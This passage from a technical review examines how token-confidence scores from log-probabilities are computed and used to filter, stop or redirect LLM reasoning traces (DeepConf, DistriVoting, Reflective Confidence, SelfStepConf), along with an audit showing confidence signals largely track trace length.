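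Anyone who has saved the top 20 log-probabilities can test the effect of k directly by computing C_k for every k from 1 to 20, without running the model again. Mallappa's 8,000 traces, which contain 22 million tokens, would be enough to show whether the ranking of traces changes with k and whether any value of k predicts correctness better than the rest.

### What dividing by 8 does

Gani and colleagues chose k = 5 because it needs much less memory and storage than k = 20 and, in their view, captures most of the local probability. They averaged C_5 over each reasoning step, divided the average by 8 and capped the result at 1 to put token confidence on the same 0-to-1 scale as their ratings of how decisive the model's wording was. They chose 8 based on the range of values in preliminary experiments.

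The constant determines what counts as complete confidence. Steps that average 8 and 12 both become 1, and Gani and colleagues acknowledge this compression at the top of the scale. C_5 also can't fall below log 5, or 1.61, so the lowest possible rescaled score is 0.20, even when the model splits all its probability equally among its top five tokens.

The constant also affects the comparison with wording, because the study uses the difference between confidence and decisiveness. Suppose a step has an average C_5 of 6 and a decisiveness of 0.75. Dividing by 8 gives a confidence of 0.75, equal to the decisiveness. Dividing by 10 gives 0.60, so the model appears to overstate its confidence. Rank correlations avoid this problem, except for ties among steps that reach 1.

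A rescaling constant that suits k = 5 does not work at k = 20. *Believe Your Model* (2026), a paper on weighting votes by confidence, reports average C_20 values for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model ranging from 13.3 on graduate-level science questions to 18.0 on a mathematics competition. Dividing these values by 8 and capping the results at 1 would turn all of them into 1. Gani and colleagues found an average rescaled C_5 of 0.909 for a DeepSeek model of the same size on competition problems, which implies an average of at least 7.3 before rescaling.

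### Problems in recording log-probabilities

Many companies don't return log-probabilities. In *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026), seven of the nine models tested did not provide them, and *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) describes this as a serious limitation of Fu and colleagues' method. Other companies cap the number. In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025), OpenAI's models returned only the top 20, and sometimes a digit that the researchers needed was missing from the list. They tried giving the missing digit either the smallest returned log-probability or a probability of effectively zero, and their results differed by less than 0.004. The filled-in value can change C_k substantially, however. If a candidate's true log-probability is −18 and a researcher fills in −100, C_20 rises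 by 4.1.

A server can report log-probabilities from before or after it applies the temperature, and the choice changes the score. In the kettle example, C_3 is 1.52 at temperature 1, 2.39 at 0.5 and 1.37 at 2. The effect is largest when one token dominates. The other tokens' log-probabilities are then roughly the gaps between their logits and the top logit, and the temperature divides those gaps. A position that scores 17 after a temperature of 0.6 is applied would score about 10 before.

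*3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), a study of how language models pick numbers, avoids the ambiguity by storing the logits. For each combination of temperature and truncation rule, it rescales the logits, truncates the distribution and renormalizes the remaining probabilities at every position. This covers 29 sampling settings with a single run of the model. Twenty saved log-probabilities would not give exact results, because the normalizing total at a new temperature depends on the whole vocabulary, but the error is usually small at temperatures below 1.

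Log-probabilities recorded after truncation can make C_k infinite. In the kettle example, a top-p of 0.95 keeps "stove", "shelf" and "table" and removes "floor" and "roof". C_3 falls only slightly, from 1.52 to 1.47, but C_4 becomes infinite. If the top token has a probability of 0.98, the same top-p removes every other token, and C_k is infinite for any k above 1.

Leaving out the infinite values makes the problem worse. Where only one token has a finite value, its probability becomes 1 and the average becomes 0, the score for the lowest possible confidence. This in effect sets k to 1 at the positions where the model is most certain. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) uses only the "available finite" probabilities for one of its scores, which measures how far the prediction for the first token is from uniform. This doesn't affect the score if all 20 are finite, but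 a position with a single finite value would score 0, the same as a uniform prediction.

Excluding tokens with a log-probability of exactly zero, meaning the model is certain of them, can also bias an average. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) averages the log-probability of the top token and excludes control tokens with a value of exactly zero. But it also describes all the tokens it keeps as "non-zero, finite". If the researchers also excluded ordinary words with a value of zero, they dropped the model's most certain predictions and made it look less confident than it was.

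*The Score Granularity Gap* found that 65–94% of the values for one kind of answer probability were above 0.99, where rounding to four decimal places makes many different values identical. For C_k, rounding does its damage at the bottom of the scale, where a probability of one in a million becomes 0.0000 and its logarithm becomes infinite. Saving log-probabilities instead of probabilities prevents this.

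Servers usually return the log-probability of the sampled token, whatever its rank. Shapiro and colleagues put it first in their list, followed by 19 alternatives. The code from Fu and colleagues discards the first entry and averages the rest. This gives the correct C_20 if the server returns the sampled token in addition to a full top 20. If the server counts the sampled token among the 20, the code averages the other 19 and usually leaves out the most likely token. Where that token is nearly certain, the score would be 17.9 instead of 17.0. Counting it twice would give 16.2. These small errors can push a trace across a threshold.

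Fu and colleagues used each model's own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, so the same sentence can contain different numbers of tokens for different models. For example, one model might write "kettle" as a single token with a score of 12. Another might write "ket", also with a score of 12, and then "tle", which is almost certain after "ket" and scores 20. The second model's average is 16, although it was no surer of the word. The score also depends on vocabulary size. A completely flat prediction scores 10.4 with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 11.9 with 150,000.

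Sharma and Chopra found no entropy threshold that worked across models and question sets. On one mathematics competition, wrong answers from a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 0.447 bits of entropy, well below the 0.720 bits for right answers from GPT-OSS-20B. These models differ in training as well as vocabulary, so vocabulary may not be the main cause. Either way, one model's raw scores are a poor guide to what counts as confident for another.

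### What a study should report about k

Besides the value of k, a paper should state how many candidates the server returned, whether the average includes the sampled token, and what sampling temperature and truncation settings were used. It should also state whether the recorded log-probabilities come from before or after those settings are applied. Mallappa, for example, reports a temperature of 0.6, a top-p of 0.95 and 20 logged log-probabilities, but doesn't specify in the description of the set-up which stage they come from. Fu and colleagues identify the exact version of vLLM, the software that ran their models, so a reader can at least look up how it behaves.

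Researchers should also report how they handled missing, infinite and zero values, and how many positions these affected. If they rescaled the scores, they should explain how they chose the constant and say how many scores reached the maximum.

The most useful addition would be results at several values of k, such as 2, 5, 10 and 20, computed from the same saved log-probabilities. If the traces for each problem keep nearly the same order across these values, the choice of k doesn't matter for that study. If an effect appears at k = 20 but not at k = 5, it comes from tokens ranked sixth or lower. The researchers should then check whether it also appears in the entropy before calling it a change in the model's confidence.

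## How is token confidence used to select, stop or redirect reasoning?

Researchers use token confidence to choose which finished traces vote on an answer, to stop weak traces before they finish, and to make a model reconsider when its confidence drops. DeepConf, from Fu and colleagues, selects and stops traces. It raised one model's accuracy a lot by discarding nine traces in ten, but it helped the others much less and sometimes lowered accuracy by several points. Reflective Confidence and SelfStepConf redirect a trace instead of discarding it. Both report gains, but neither experiment shows that the gains came from acting at the moment of low confidence.

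### How DeepConf scores a trace

The simplest score for a trace is the mean of C_20 over all its tokens. Fu and colleagues object that the mean can hide a short breakdown in an otherwise confident trace, and that it can't be computed until the trace is complete.

DeepConf therefore uses group confidence, the average of C_20 over the most recent 2,048 tokens (1,024 in some versions). The window moves forward one token at a time, so neighbouring groups overlap almost entirely. DeepConf can then score a trace in several ways.

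| Score | Calculation | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Mean trace confidence | Average C_20 over every token | Overall quality |
| Lowest group confidence | Smallest group average in the trace | The single worst passage |
| Bottom-10% group confidence | Average of the lowest tenth of the group averages | The weak passages taken together |
| Tail confidence | Average C_20 over the last 2,048 tokens | Mistakes close to the answer |

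Suppose a trace of 8,192 tokens has average confidences of 18, 17, 13 and 19 in its four quarters. Its mean confidence is 16.75 and its tail confidence is 19, so both look high. Its lowest group confidence is 13 or a little less, which reflects the drop in the third quarter.

Fu and colleagues plotted these scores for traces from one mathematics contest. The tail and bottom-10% scores separated correct traces from incorrect ones more clearly than the mean did. But the plot pools 30 problems, so some of the separation may only reflect how hard each problem was.

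### Weighting a vote and filtering it

In a weighted vote, each trace adds its confidence score, rather than one vote, to the total for its answer. In a filtered vote, DeepConf keeps only the top 10% or top 90% of traces by confidence, then holds a weighted vote among them. The five invented traces below show how different the effects can be.

| Trace | Answer | Mean | Lowest group | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
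| 1 | 204 | 17.0 | 16.2 | 18.1 |
| 2 | 204 | 16.8 | 15.9 | 17.7 |
| 3 | 216 | 17.2 | 13.1 | 16.0 |
| 4 | 216 | 16.1 | 14.0 | 15.5 |
| 5 | 216 | 15.9 | 13.6 | 15.1 |

Majority voting selects 216 by three votes to two. Weighting by tail confidence doesn't change the result, because 216 gets 16.0 + 15.5 + 15.1 = 46.6 and 204 gets 18.1 + 17.7 = 35.8. But if DeepConf keeps only the two traces with the highest tail confidence, 204 wins because both traces give that answer. Filtering by each trace's lowest group confidence keeps the same two traces. Filtering by mean confidence keeps traces 3 and 1, and 216 wins by 17.2 to 17.0.

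Weighting has little effect on the vote because C_20 varies so little. To overturn a three-to-two vote, the two minority traces would need an average score more than 1.5 times that of the majority. Even the averages for whole benchmarks in *Believe Your Model* differed by less than that. Filtering gives the discarded traces a weight of zero, so a gap of one or two points in confidence is enough to remove them, whether or not they are correct. If the correct answer here is 216, the tail filter has turned a right result into a wrong one.

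### What filtering gained and lost

Fu and colleagues generated a pool of 4,096 complete traces for each problem. In each run, they drew 512 traces from the pool and took a vote, and the reported accuracy is the average of 64 runs. They tested five open models, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-8B (a version of Qwen3-8B trained on the output of the much larger DeepSeek-R1). The questions came from GPQA Diamond and four sets of contest mathematics: AIME24 and AIME25 (the 2024 and 2025 editions of an American invitational exam for school students), HMMT25 (a tournament run by Harvard and MIT students) and BRUMO25 (a Brown University olympiad). The table gives accuracy in percent for some of the largest gains and losses, and the average over all 23 combinations of model and question set.

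| Model and questions | Majority vote | Weighted by mean | Top 10% by mean | Top 10% by tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME25 | 82.3 | 82.3 | 88.6 | 87.4 |
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT25 | 69.6 | 69.9 | 84.3 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME24 | 85.3 | 85.7 | 93.2 | 89.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME25 | 82.6 | 82.7 | 74.0 | 75.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME25 | 97.0 | 97.1 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT25 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 80.3 | 88.9 |
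| Average of 23 | 83.0 | 83.0 | 83.9 | 84.5 |

Weighting by mean confidence left average accuracy at 83.0% and never changed a result by more than 0.4 points, so the gains came from filtering. Keeping the top 10% by tail confidence raised accuracy in 16 of the 23 combinations and lowered it in six. DeepSeek-8B accounted for about four-fifths of the total improvement. The average gain across the 18 combinations with the other four models was only 0.4 points.

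Fu and colleagues also filtered by the average confidence of the first 10% of each trace, where the model mostly restates the problem and plans. This filter keeps about 51 traces, as the other 10% filters do, but average accuracy fell to 81.9%. Keeping fewer traces therefore doesn't help by itself, and the improvement from tail filtering must depend on which traces are kept. Tail filtering may not select for better reasoning, though, because Mallappa found that DeepConf's score largely tracks trace length, which predicts correctness on its own.

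AIME25 and HMMT25 have only 30 problems each, so one problem is worth 3.3 percentage points. On AIME25, DeepSeek-8B's rise from 82.3% to 87.4% is about one and a half problems, and GPT-OSS-120B's rise from 97.0% to 99.9% is less than one. GPT-OSS-120B's fall on HMMT25 is just over one problem. Only DeepSeek-8B's gain on HMMT25 is large, at about four problems. Averaging over 64 runs gives precise results for these two contests, but the runs all draw on the same traces for the same problems, so we can't tell from them whether a filter would work on another contest.

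Fu and colleagues attribute the losses to problems on which the most confident traces agree on a wrong answer, so that a strict filter removes the traces that would have outvoted them. They recommend keeping the top 90% of traces when stability matters. This setting is safe mainly because it hardly changes the vote. With lowest group confidence as the score, it changed the best accuracy in 20 tests on contest mathematics by between −0.21 and +0.73 points. Keeping the top 10% changed it by between −4.69 and +9.38 points, with 12 gains and eight losses.

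The best cut-off also varies, and a user without an answer key cannot find it directly. For Qwen3-8B on AIME25, accuracy fell steadily as the filter got stricter, from 82.7% when it kept 90% of the traces to 77.9% when it kept 10%. For Qwen3-32B on HMMT25, keeping 25% worked best.

### Stopping weak traces early

Filtering finished traces saves no computation, since the model has already generated them. For each problem, DeepConf's online version estimates a confidence cut-off from a few complete traces, then stops any new trace whose confidence falls below it.

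1. The model writes 16 complete warm-up traces, and DeepConf records the lowest group confidence of each.
2. DeepConf sets a stopping threshold from these 16 scores. The version called DeepConf-low uses the 90th percentile, and DeepConf-high uses the 10th.
3. The model writes further traces. DeepConf stops a trace as soon as its group confidence falls below the threshold.
4. Traces that reach an answer without falling below the threshold take part in a confidence-weighted vote.
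5. DeepConf stops sampling when the leading answer holds at least 95% of the total weight, or when it has started 512 traces.

DeepConf-low and DeepConf-high are named for the share of traces they keep. DeepConf-low keeps about 10%, so it has a higher confidence threshold than DeepConf-high, which keeps about 90% and stops only the least confident traces.

The method uses lowest group confidence because a minimum can never rise as a trace gets longer. Once one window drops below the threshold, the trace's score will stay below it, so stopping the trace gives the same result as finishing it and filtering it out. The only approximation is the threshold, which is noisy for DeepConf-low because it depends on roughly the two highest of 16 warm-up scores. DeepSeek-8B's accuracy on HMMT25 was 76.8% with 8 warm-up traces, 77.6% with 16 and 78.2% with 32, compared with 79.0% when the filter used every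 finished trace.

DeepConf-low reduced token use most for GPT-OSS-120B on AIME25, where it used 49 million tokens, 84.7% fewer than the 323 million used by majority voting with 512 traces. Accuracy rose slightly, from 97.1% to 97.9%. On the four mathematics contests, DeepConf-low used between 44% and 85% fewer tokens, depending on the model. Accuracy rose by 5.8 points for DeepSeek-8B on AIME24 and by 7.8 on HMMT25, but fell by 4.4 for Qwen3-8B on AIME25. DeepConf-high used between 17% and 59% fewer tokens, with accuracy almost unchanged.

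Much of that saving has little to do with confidence. Fu and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B on AIME24 with and without the 95% consensus rule, so each part's contribution can be estimated separately.

| Method | Tokens (millions) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, always 512 traces | 200 | 84.8 |
| DeepConf-high, no consensus rule | 194 | 86.35 |
| DeepConf-high with consensus rule | 88 | 86.35 |
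| DeepConf-low, no consensus rule | 140 | 89.48 |
| DeepConf-low with consensus rule | 66 | 89.48 |

Stopping low-confidence traces saved DeepConf-high only 3% of its tokens. Nearly all of its 56% saving came from a consensus rule, which ends the vote once the answers agree. For DeepConf-low, stopping low-confidence traces saved 30%, and the consensus rule then removed more than half of the remaining tokens. Majority voting can also use a consensus rule, and researchers had published such rules in 2023 and 2024, but the baseline had none. The headline figure therefore overstates how many tokens the confidence signal saves.

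### Do other researchers find the same?

*Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* tested tail confidence on five reasoning models and four sets of science and mathematics problems, with up to 128 traces per problem. Across the 20 combinations of model and problem set, the within-problem AUROC of tail confidence ranged from 0.349 to 0.755, with three values above 0.7 and six below 0.5. For Ministral3-14B, it was below 0.5 on every set. Wrong traces from that model usually had higher confidence than correct traces for the same problem, so a filter that keeps the most confident traces would tend to keep the wrong ones. Tail confidence did better than bottom-10% confidence in all but one combination, which agrees with Fu and colleagues' preference for the end of the trace.

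The paper's own alternative cuts each trace at 75% of its length, has the model write the rest again, and checks whether the same answer comes back, without using any probabilities. Right answers come back more often than wrong ones. With GPT-OSS-120B on a 2026 tournament, for example, 88% of right answers reappeared, compared with 48% of wrong ones. This test had the highest AUROC in 15 of the 20 combinations. Writing the second ending takes extra tokens, but in the median case the method still matched the best accuracy of majority voting with 4.6 times fewer tokens overall.

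*Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) used 128 traces per question and found that DeepConf's scores barely changed the majority vote, except when keeping only the top 10% of traces left about 13 voters. The paper attributes that filter's weaker results to the smaller sample and does not treat them as evidence against filtering in general. This is fair, but few users will generate 512 traces for one question. Outside mathematics, *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* applied DeepConf to models that operate websites. The best version completed 43.8% of the tasks in one benchmark, compared with 43.2% for majority voting.

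Early stopping also requires confidence to distinguish weak traces from strong ones before they finish. *One-Token Verification for Reasoning Correctness Estimation* (2026) plotted average confidence over the course of 32 traces for each of three problems, and DeepConf's curves for right and wrong traces overlapped heavily. Three examples from a paper promoting a rival method are weak evidence, but they are consistent with Fu and colleagues' finding that confidence early in a trace is uninformative.

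Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Optimization with Confidence Dynamics*, suggest that the change in confidence matters more than its level. They sampled 512 traces per question from four models on AIME25 and divided each trace into ten equal parts. On average, C_20 rose more from the first part to the last in correct traces than in wrong ones, and in some wrong traces it fell. Their score adds a multiple of this rise to the trace's mean confidence. They also reduce the influence of the vote count, which otherwise outweighs confidence. The method did better than majority voting and DeepConf on contest mathematics. However, the best multiple differs between models, and they set it using a few questions with known answers.

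### Fitting the cut-off to each problem

*Believe Your Model* replaces DeepConf's fixed percentage with a cut-off that depends on the traces. Its voting method, DistriVoting, assumes that the confidence scores for a problem come from two overlapping bell curves, with the curve for right traces centred at a higher confidence than the curve for wrong ones. It fits both curves without using the correct answers, then keeps the traces that belong to the higher-confidence curve.

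DistriVoting also takes a vote among the discarded traces, favouring the least confident, and treats the winning answer as probably wrong. If this answer differs from the provisional winner among the kept traces, the method removes every kept trace that gives the suspect answer and fits the curves again. It then divides the remaining traces into ten confidence bands, takes a vote within each band, and holds a final vote among the band winners.

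With 128 traces per question from the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, majority voting averaged 73.1% over five benchmarks. Keeping the most confident half of the traces gave 74.8%, the two fitted curves gave 76.6% and the full method gave 77.0%. For Qwen3-32B, the corresponding figures were 73.9%, 75.2%, 75.8% and 76.0%. The fitted curves accounted for most of the improvement over majority voting, and the later steps added only 0.4 points for DeepSeek and 0.2 for Qwen.

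The paper uses the 50% filter to represent DeepConf, although Fu and colleagues kept either 10% or 90%. The choice matters for the DeepSeek model. In the paper's own test of fixed cut-offs with 256 traces, keeping the top 10% averages 77.1% over the same five benchmarks, compared with 77.0% for the fitted curves and 77.5% for the full method. The adaptive method therefore has little or no advantage here over the simple filter it was meant to improve. It may be more useful where 10% is a bad choice. For Qwen3-8B, the best fixed cut-off ranged from 6% on one benchmark to 96% on another.

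The fitted curves also do poorly at classifying individual traces as right or wrong. They classified 60.5% of the DeepSeek model's traces correctly, but 69.3% of the traces were right, so calling every trace right would have been more accurate. The filter still helps because it raises the share of right traces in the vote to 77.6%. However, the filter always splits the traces into two groups, even when all the traces for a problem are right or all are wrong.

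### Asking the model to reflect

Discarding a trace wastes the work already in it, and the model may have made only one mistake. *Reflective Confidence* (Zeng, Yang and Wang, 2025) uses the same drop in group confidence to trigger a correction instead. When a trace's group confidence falls below the 10th percentile of the warm-up scores, the system pauses the trace and prompts the model with the original problem, the partial trace and an instruction to find and correct errors. It then adds the model's correction to the partial trace, and the model continues from there.

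They tested this with Qwen3-8B on the 30 AIME25 problems, using 16 warm-up traces and 16 more. For comparison, they also tried restarting, which goes back to the last sentence and regenerates from there without a new prompt.

| What happens at low confidence | Problems solved (of 30) | Accuracy (%) | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (majority vote) | 21 | 70.0 | 16.7 |
| Discard the trace (DeepConf) | 22 | 73.3 | 15.6 |
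| Restart from the last sentence | 23 | 76.7 | 16.5 |
| Prompt the model to reflect | 25 | 83.3 | 18.0 |

Reflection solved four more problems than majority voting, three more than discarding and two more than restarting. With only two traces per problem, the totals were 19 for voting, 21 for DeepConf and 24 for reflection. These differences are small and come from one contest, and the paper reports no repeated runs. Even if reflection solved the same 21 problems as the majority vote and four others, a sign test would give a p-value of 0.125, above the usual significance threshold.

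The 70.0% baseline also looks low. In *Believe Your Model*, majority voting with 128 traces from the same model scored 77.2% on the same contest, and Fu and colleagues got 82.6% with 512. Larger votes must explain part of the difference, but some of reflection's lead may come from an unlucky or weaker baseline run.

Zeng and colleagues also report a salvage rate, the share of interrupted traces that end in the right answer. It was 65.8% with reflection and 35.4% with restarting. Some interrupted traces would have recovered without help, so the rate doesn't measure how many the intervention saved. Fu and colleagues report that an ordinary single trace from Qwen3-8B is right about 68% of the time on this contest. Low-confidence traces are probably worse than average, but how much worse is unknown because the experiment doesn't include interrupted traces that the model simply continued.

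The comparison with restarting suggests that the reflection prompt adds something beyond another attempt, but reflection used 9% more tokens than restarting and 15% more than discarding. The prompt also repeats the problem and instructs the model to look for mistakes, which could help at any point in a trace. Triggering the same prompt equally often at random points would test whether low confidence is a good moment for it. The researchers didn't run that test or try reflecting in every trace.

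The paper's printed formula for token confidence also lacks the minus sign, although higher values are meant to indicate more confidence. A program that followed this formula would interrupt the model where its predictions were most sharply peaked. The omission is probably a misprint, since the paper's example shows an interruption where the model is clearly reasoning in circles.

### Inserting "wait"

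SelfStepConf, the other method in *Believe Your Model*, makes the model's next word "wait" when its confidence drops. It treats each paragraph of the trace as a step, averages C_20 over the step and compares the result with a moving average of earlier steps. It intervenes if the step scores below 80% of the moving average and also below the previous step. Otherwise it updates the moving average, giving 80% of the weight to the old value and 20% to the new step.

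Suppose the moving average is 17 and the next step scores 16. That is 94% of the average, so the model continues, and the average becomes 16.8. If the following step scores 13, or 77% of the average, the system inserts "wait" by swapping its probability with that of the most likely token. The set of probabilities stays the same, so the insertion doesn't change C_20 at that position. Fu and colleagues list "wait" among the words that accompany falling confidence and damaged reasoning, but this system inserts it as a remedy.

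For the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, SelfStepConf raised the average accuracy of a single trace from 65.97% to 67.06%. All 16 models in the paper improved, by between 0.01 and 2.46 points. However, the results for two of the models match each other to two decimal places on four of the five benchmarks, which suggests a copying error. The paper also compared four inserted words, using 64 traces per question.

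| Inserted word | AIME24 (%) | AIME25 (%) | Average of five benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "wait" | 82.86 | 75.07 | 67.06 |
| "Wait" | 85.45 | 73.80 | 66.87 |
| "Hmm" | 84.85 | 73.00 | 66.78 |
| "Alternatively" | 83.02 | 72.97 | 66.85 |

The averages differ by less than 0.3 points. The gaps on single contests are larger but inconsistent. Capitalising "wait" gained 2.6 points on AIME24 and lost 1.3 on AIME25, which looks like noise. The comparison shows that the exact wording matters little. However, all four words prompt the model to reconsider, and the paper did not test a neutral word such as "so", which would be needed to tell whether the meaning matters.

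Extra computation can't explain SelfStepConf's gain. With the trigger at the chosen setting, 80% of the moving average, the DeepSeek model received between one and two insertions per trace and wrote 15,718 tokens on average. With the trigger lowered to 20%, so that it almost never fired, the model wrote 15,692. It is less clear how much of the gain is real. The 20% setting should be nearly the same procedure as the baseline, but its accuracy was 66.28%, compared with 65.97% for the baseline. Measured against the 20% setting, the gain is 0.78 points instead of 1.09.

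The gain also appears only near the chosen settings. The paper tested nine weights for the old moving average, from 0.1 to 0.9. The chosen weight of 0.8 gave 67.06%, while the others gave between 65.58% and 66.35%, no better than an inactive trigger. Moving the trigger from 80% to 70% gave 65.88%. A method that detected reasoning errors should not depend so much on these details, and choosing the best of several settings on the test questions makes any method look better. However, "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively" all scored above 66.7%, and it would be odd for 16 models to improve by chance. A real gain of about half a point for this model seems plausible.

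When the trace was divided into steps by fixed windows of 2,048 tokens instead of by paragraphs, the trigger fired about 0.4 times per trace, yet average accuracy was 62.70%, more than three points below the baseline. On GPQA Diamond, the traces grew from about 9,700 tokens to 13,400. One inserted word in every two or three traces seems unlikely to cause such large changes, so the runs probably also differed in some other way that had a larger effect than the gain the paper reports.

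SelfStepConf's insertions made no difference in a weighted vote among all 128 traces, where the DeepSeek model scored 73.30% with and without them. They raised the score only when the traces were filtered with the fitted curves, from 76.64% to 77.24%. The paper argues that the insertions push the confidence of right and wrong traces further apart, which would help a filter more than a plain vote. Like Reflective Confidence, SelfStepConf wasn't compared with the same number of insertions at random paragraph breaks, so the results don't show whether the trigger adds anything beyond occasionally writing "wait".

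## Do confident traces give more correct answers once their length is taken into account?

DeepConf's filters raised accuracy for some models, but a filter that keeps the most confident traces may mostly keep the shortest ones. Shorter traces are more often correct, and counting tokens requires no log-probabilities. In October 2026 Mallappa tested a small reasoning model and found that DeepConf's lowest group confidence predicted correctness no better than chance after correcting for length. Nobody appears to have published the same check for the larger models and harder contests where DeepConf raised accuracy most, so confidence may still help predict correctness there.

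### Shorter traces are more often right

In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025), Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues sampled 20 traces per question from four open reasoning models and left out those that never finished. For each question, they compared the shortest trace, the longest and a random one. The table shows average accuracy in percent over three mathematics contests.

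| Model | Shortest trace | Random trace | Longest trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| LN-Super-49B | 63.4 | 47.7 | 28.9 |
| R1-32B | 60.0 | 55.5 | 37.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1 | 68.9 | 56.7 |
| R1-670B | 83.3 | 78.2 | 58.9 |

With GPQA Diamond included, the longest trace was less accurate than a random one in all 16 combinations of model and question set, and the shortest was more accurate in 12. Length is therefore better for ruling out bad traces than for finding the best one. As the number of traces grew, an ordinary majority vote overtook the single shortest trace in three of the four models. A vote among the first three traces to finish did better than a vote among all the traces for nearly all models and sample sizes.

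This pattern holds among traces for the same question. Hassid and colleagues point out that harder questions need longer reasoning, so a trace can also be long because its question is hard. *U-Space* (2026), a paper on where uncertainty in language models comes from, found that the median wrong trace was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median correct one on four benchmarks. Those medians combine different questions, so difficulty probably accounts for part of the gap.

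Correct traces are not always shorter. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, found that longer traces tended to be more accurate on three of four question sets when GPT-OSS-120B ran at its low reasoning setting. Wang and colleagues, who proposed scoring the rise in confidence over a trace, found that correct traces were generally shorter, but not for Google's Gemma model on HMMT25.

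### How the audit separated confidence from length

Mallappa used a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained to imitate its much larger R1. The model wrote 16 traces for each of 200 competition problems from MATH500 and 300 grade-school problems from GSM8K, with a limit of 8,192 tokens per trace. A single trace was right 78.6% of the time on MATH500 and 86.2% on GSM8K. Mallappa counted traces that hit the limit as wrong but excluded them from the AUROC, because otherwise any score that detected unfinished traces would have looked good.

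To remove the effect of length, Mallappa subtracted each problem's average score and average log length from those of its traces, then fitted a single straight line over all problems to predict score from length. The corrected ranking uses only the part of the score that the line does not predict.

Suppose that a score falls by 1 whenever a trace doubles in length, whether or not its answer is correct. Two correct traces of 2,000 and 4,000 tokens score 17 and 16, and two wrong traces of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens score 16 and 15. If each correct trace is paired with each wrong one, the correct trace scores higher in three of the four pairs and ties in the other, so the AUROC is 0.875. After the correction for length, all four traces score zero and the AUROC falls to 0.5, because the correct traces had scored higher only by being shorter.

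The table shows the within-problem AUROC in the real data, with 95% intervals for some of the corrected values. The spectral detector is based on how quickly confidence fluctuates from token to token.

| Ranking | MATH500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest trace first | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| Lowest group confidence | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Lowest group confidence, length removed | 0.486 (0.372–0.607) | 0.520 (0.463–0.575) |
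| Learned spectral detector | 0.566 | 0.644 |
| Learned spectral detector, length removed | 0.509 | 0.601 (0.543–0.657) |

On MATH500, ranking traces by shortness beat ranking them by lowest group confidence by 0.130, though the interval runs from 0.019 to 0.257. On GSM8K, the two performed equally well. Once length was taken into account, neither lowest group confidence nor mean confidence did better than chance on either benchmark. The intervals are wide enough to allow a modest signal, particularly on MATH500, but any remaining signal is too small to detect with this many problems.

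On MATH500, an average that gives most weight to roughly the last 256 tokens scored 0.684, better than the 0.585 for DeepConf's 2,048-token window but below the 0.715 for length. On GSM8K, no window did better than DeepConf's own.

Removing length could also remove a real effect of confidence. If a model gets confused, its confidence may drop and it may also write more while it tries to recover. Low confidence would then be an early sign of confusion, but correcting for length would attribute all of the shared signal to length. The audit therefore can't show that confidence is unrelated to errors, only that a finished trace's lowest group confidence added no detectable information about correctness once its length was known.

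### Why the lowest window falls as a trace gets longer

A longer trace has more windows, so its lowest window confidence tends to be lower. In the same way, the coldest day in ten years is usually colder than the coldest day in one year, even if the climate hasn't changed.

This effect would be tiny if each token's confidence were independent of its neighbours'. Averaging 2,048 independent values divides their standard deviation by about 45, the square root of 2,048, so all the windows would have nearly the same average. But confidence drifts slowly. Mallappa measured its power spectrum, which describes how much of a signal's variation comes from slow changes and how much from fast ones. Power fell with frequency roughly as it does in 1/f noise, where slow drifts dominate. A long moving average smooths out fast fluctuations but leaves these drifts largely intact.

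Mallappa tested this explanation within individual traces of at least 6,144 tokens, so differences between traces could not affect the result. Extending the scored part of a trace from its first 2,048 tokens to its first 6,144 lowered the minimum by 0.74 on MATH500 and 0.40 on GSM8K. Two artificial versions of each trace help explain the fall.

- **Shuffled tokens.** Putting the same confidence values in random order destroys the slow drift. The minimum then fell by only 0.15.
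- **Randomised phases.** Any signal can be written as a sum of waves. Shifting each wave by a random amount keeps the strength of the slow and fast waves but changes where the peaks and dips occur. The minimum then fell by 1.10 on MATH500 and 0.75 on GSM8K.

The first test shows that the order of the values matters. The second shows that slow drift alone can produce a fall at least as large as the real one. The fall from drift is about 50% larger than the real one on MATH500, and the excess is greater on GSM8K, so real traces aren't just random drift with the right spectrum. The fall from drift may be too large because confidence often rises towards the end of a real trace, and a steady rise adds slow variation to the spectrum without creating a new low point late in the trace.

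The explanation fits MATH500 better than GSM8K. Among right answers on MATH500, the rank correlation with length was −0.50 for lowest group confidence but only −0.08 for mean confidence, so taking the minimum created most of the dependence. On GSM8K, 75% of the answered traces were shorter than 2,048 tokens, so they had only one window and their lowest group confidence was the same as their mean confidence. Mean confidence itself fell with length on GSM8K, with a correlation of −0.50, which taking a minimum can't explain.

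*U-Space* lengthened traces without adding information that should change the model's certainty, and kept the question and answer fixed. Some uncertainty estimates rose and others fell, because they aggregate tokens differently. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) found no consistent relationship across models between reasoning length and changes in confidence. A result about the lowest-confidence window in a trace therefore shouldn't be extended to every confidence measure.

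### A weak signal in the fluctuations

The spectrum of confidence differed slightly between right and wrong traces in ways that length did not explain. Rapid changes over two or three tokens made up slightly more of the variation in wrong traces, while fluctuations with a period of about 18 tokens, roughly a short sentence or one step of an equation, made up more of it in right traces. Mallappa suggests that right traces may move through their steps at a steadier rhythm, but did not test this.

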